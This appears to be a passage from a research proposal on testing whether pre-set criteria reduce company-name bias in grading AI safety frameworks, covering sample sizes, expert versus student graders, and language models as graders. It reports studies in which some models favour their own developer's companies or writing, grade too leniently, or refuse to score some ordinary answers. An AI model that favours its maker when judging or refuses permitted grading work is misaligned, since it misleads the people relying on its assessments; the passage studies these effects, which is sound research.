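| 0.5 | 126 | 504 |
| 0.3 | 349 | 1,396 |
| 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |

The Future of Life Institute's panel has seven members, fewer than two per cell, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than four standard deviations. Even 504 graders might be too few, because fixed criteria can't remove more bias than there is. If the name shifted open grades by 0.3 standard deviations and early criteria halved that shift, d would be 0.15, and the experiment would need almost 5,600 people. Detecting a name effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take only about 126 people in total, so it would make sense to test for that first.

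The researchers should also check where any bias enters, which they could do by recalculating every grade with equal weights. If the name effect in the open group disappeared, graders had probably been choosing weights to suit the company. If it remained, they had been reading or scoring the text differently depending on the company, and fixing the weights early would do little to prevent that.

The text could also contain a serious flaw that none of the indicators covers, such as a testing schedule that lets the company release a model before the results are in. If graders with fixed criteria missed the flaw more often, that would be a drawback of early criteria to weigh against any reduction in bias.

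This design tests early criteria under the most favorable conditions, because graders set them without knowing the company's name, which real graders usually know. A third group could learn the name, set its criteria and only then read the text. With 126 people for each of the two names, this would add 252 graders. If early criteria worked only when graders didn't know the name, they would be much less useful for scorecards.

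### Fewer graders, or less expert ones

There may not be 504 people who know safety frameworks well and are willing to take part. One solution is to have each grader score two similar texts, one under each name, with the researchers swapping the names for half the graders. A harsh grader would mark both texts down, so the harshness would cancel out:

n per group = 4(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here r is the correlation between a grader's scores for the two texts. If r is 0.5 and d is 0.5, the experiment needs 126 graders instead of 504, half with fixed criteria and half with open ones. If each grader scored four pairs of texts, as few as 32 graders might be enough, but only if everyone reacted to the names in the same way. Graders who saw the same two names repeatedly might also guess the purpose and try to look fair. Adding texts under other companies' names would make the purpose less obvious.

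The researchers could instead recruit people with less expertise, such as policy students or compliance staff. They would be easier to find, but they probably have weaker opinions about AI companies, so a small name effect among them wouldn't show that experts are unbiased. Their scores might also be noisier. In *MetaGAI* (2026), two students specialising in language processing rated 100 model and data cards, and their scores correlated at only 0.44. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), three AI safety researchers mostly gave similar scores when they judged how far policy documents overlapped. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap to expertise, so an experiment with students should include some experts for comparison.

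### Language models as graders

Grading with language models is so cheap that cost hardly limits the sample size. The *AI Transparency Atlas* had three models vote on how fully companies had documented each subject. Popov collected 10,944 marks for about $36. At that rate, 504 marks would cost less than $2, although Popov's texts were much shorter than a typical framework.

But all 504 marks come from one model, so they measure one grader's tendencies very precisely rather than sampling 504 people. They could show whether fixed criteria reduce that model's bias, but not whether the criteria would reduce bias in human graders.

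Studies from 2026 suggest that models are better at checking whether a document contains something than at judging whether it is good enough. In *HelpBench* (2026), which covers advice on privacy, safety and security, a model's scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on more subjective ones about how the advice was delivered. The researchers had repeatedly revised the descriptions of the subjective criteria to bring the model's scores closer to their own. A grader could make similar revisions using old frameworks, but would have to stop before the new one came out.

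Models can also grade too generously. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) compared a model with human raters on a 28-item checklist for medical reports. The model's scores averaged 96% and the human raters' 82%. For example, the model accepted code that was "available upon request", while the human raters wanted it online. A model that lenient might give full marks to a company that promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

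In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), a model broadly matched human graders but tended to avoid the lowest rating. That tendency would be a serious fault in a grader of safety frameworks, since SaferAI gives many scores of 0.

The choice of model also matters. The five models that Semitsu and colleagues tested differed from the human experts by an average of one to two points on a scale from 0 to 5, and sometimes disagreed widely with each other. All five were open models, and stronger models may do better. *MetaGAI* used several models together because one of them had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.19 with the two students. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), two models agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other, but one refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. A model might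 also refuse to score a passage about biological weapons, so the rubric should specify in advance how to handle refusals.

Even the software around a model can change the marks it gives. When Popov sent a short economics text to Claude Sonnet 5.5 through one service, the model gave it an average mark of 3.6 out of 10. When another Claude model passed the same text to Sonnet 5.5, the average was 5.6. A preregistered grading plan would therefore have to name the model, the instructions and the software.

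### Do language models favour named companies?

Popov gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four human-written texts under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude", and asked them to mark the writing quality. Changing the filename usually moved the average mark by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, and the models didn't consistently favour their own family. But the effects on individual texts could be larger. Claude marked one text 0.75 points higher under its own label than under rival labels, and another 0.56 points lower. An experiment with only one invented framework could therefore give a misleading answer, whether the graders were models or people.

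Finke and Casper found a clearer pattern when they asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own companies over others, but models from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not. On a scale where 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model was the least biased, although it might also have been better at recognising a test.

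The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because marking prose is a different task from judging a company's conduct. Grading a safety framework is closer to judging conduct, so it would be unwise to let a company's model grade that company's framework.

Removing the company's name should help. The models that scored the answers in Finke and Casper's study didn't know which company's model had written them, and showed no bias towards their own company. But a model could probably recognise a well-known framework from its terms, and it might also respond to the style. Popov's second experiment used 90 AI-written texts with no author's name in the filename. The OpenAI and Google models gave their own family's writing 0.34 and 0.55 points more than expected, while Claude gave its own 0.28 points less. If a company drafted its framework with its own model, removing the name might not be enough.

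Models could still help with the experiment on human graders. Researchers could first test dozens of invented frameworks on models from several companies to find unclear indicators and texts that reveal their supposed author. They could then fix the texts and register the analysis before recruiting anyone.
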